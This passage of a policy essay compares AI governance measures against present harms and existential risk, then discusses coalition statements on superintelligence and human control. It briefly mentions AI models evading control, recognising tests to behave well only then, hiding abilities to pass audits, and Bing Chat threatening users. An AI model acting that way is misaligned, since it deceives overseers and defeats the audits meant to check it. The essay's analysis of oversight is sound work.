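Some measures would help against both present harms and a decisive catastrophe, so the case for joint action does not depend on accumulative risk. The table compares six common proposals. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model on suitable computers.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against existential risk |
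|---|---|---|
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Encourages care by punishing smaller accidents, but nobody could sue after an extinction |
| Outside audits | Can reveal biased errors and false claims about a product | Can reveal dangerous abilities or attempts to evade control, unless the model recognises the test |
| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns that individual victims cannot see | Reveals near misses, if the rules cover events that injured nobody |
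| Bias testing | Finds groups that a system treats worse than others | Little direct use, though it may help to preserve trust in institutions |
| Limits on training compute | Little, since many harmful systems are small | Can delay the most capable models, but not improvements made after training |
| Protection of model weights | Little, though it stops thieves from removing safeguards against abuse | Keeps dangerous models from terrorists and hostile states, but does not make the developer's own use safe |

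Liability, audits and incident reporting can serve both concerns, while the other three measures mainly serve one. Even the shared measures need careful design. Brauner and Chan note that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could one day catch an AI that was subverting human control. But testing for bias requires photographs of many different people and a count of the errors, while testing for deception requires extensive access to the model and a way to tell whether it is behaving well only because it has recognised the test. A law that simply required "an audit" might produce only one of these kinds of audit.

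Incident reporting could easily leave out one of the two concerns too. California's frontier AI law arguably did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and it was never meant to cover wrongful arrests. A single system could accept reports of both injuries to individuals and near misses in laboratories, but its staff would have to pick out the few reports that pointed to a larger danger from thousands of routine ones.

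Brauner and Chan's other joint proposals include government monitoring of large uses of computing power. This would probably not have detected the Dutch tax office's model, because scoring benefit applications takes little computing power. They also want people to oversee critical decisions, which could help with both concerns, but only if the overseer is willing to disagree with the AI's output. Research on how to get people to check that output properly would be useful to detectives as well as to engineers supervising AI agents.

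### When one measure makes another danger worse

Open-weight models are the clearest source of conflict. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, keeping its weights secret might prevent a disaster, since nobody can recall them once they are public. But secrecy makes outside researchers depend on the developer for access and gives a few companies more control over a technology that many others need.

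Each camp's concerns can support either side of this dispute. People have used open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, so some present harms are also a reason for restrictions. But restrictions may concentrate power, which is one of the dangers in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario. Restricting open models could therefore make a decisive catastrophe less likely and an accumulative one more likely.

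Her recommendations for governments show the same tension. For decisive risk, she favours centralised controls like those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of separate bodies that monitor different parts of society and share what they find. Governments could set up both, but an agency powerful enough to control all advanced AI would itself need monitoring.

A reasonable compromise would restrict only models that testers consider dangerous and give independent researchers secure access to them. Most open models could then remain open. The weakness of this approach is that a dangerous model might pass the tests by hiding its abilities.

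Fixing a visible fault can also create false confidence about hidden ones. Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, and AI companies afterwards usually adjusted their public products to prevent similar behaviour. But Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of instructions could still produce it in Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released more than a year later. Someone who had used only the adjusted products might easily have thought that developers had solved the problem.

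Even a complete fix could have a downside. A benefits system that never made false accusations would spare families like those in the Netherlands, but it would also make it easier to replace the officials who run it, including people like Sandra Palmen, who warned that her own office was acting unlawfully. More reliable AI gives employers a stronger reason to replace people, which is the process Kulveit and colleagues fear. Governments should still fix faulty systems, but they should also decide which jobs they want people to keep.

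### Attempts at alliance

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, tried to unite people with very different worries about AI. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. The statement's introduction mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties as well as extinction.

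Bengio and Hinton signed the open letter against superintelligence development. So did Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two right-wing media figures allied with Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* also lists Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, and Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 71,000 people eventually signed.

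The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement but were not among the prominent signatories of the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Leading critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender apparently weren't either. Not signing is different from publicly refusing, but neither absence is surprising. The companies hoped to build superintelligence, and people who consider it a fantasy have little reason to ask for a ban. A government could also adopt the ban in full without helping anyone whom police had wrongly arrested.

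A second attempt covered more present-day concerns. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, warns of a "race to replace" people as workers, caregivers and companions, and of power concentrated in unaccountable institutions. This is close to the argument about gradual disempowerment, in ordinary political language. More than 40 organisations joined. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, says they included labour unions, faith groups and both conservative and progressive bodies. Bannon supported this effort too.

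According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the declaration has 34 principles under five themes: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. Discrimination is not one of the themes, though principles on liberty or accountability could cover it. Not making it a theme may have made it easier for conservatives and progressives to sign the same document, but discrimination is one of the harms that Buolamwini and Gebru have spent years documenting.

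The Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on existential risk, was behind both documents, so these alliances began in one camp. The two camps can also help each other without a formal alliance. Arvind Narayanan once believed that existential risk was a distraction but later said he had been wrong. He observed that since President Biden's executive order, both camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

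Signing a joint statement requires little of a group. Lobbying for a measure that did nothing for its own cause would be a better sign of a lasting alliance, for example if safety groups lobbied for limits on police use of facial recognition, or civil rights groups for the protection of model weights.
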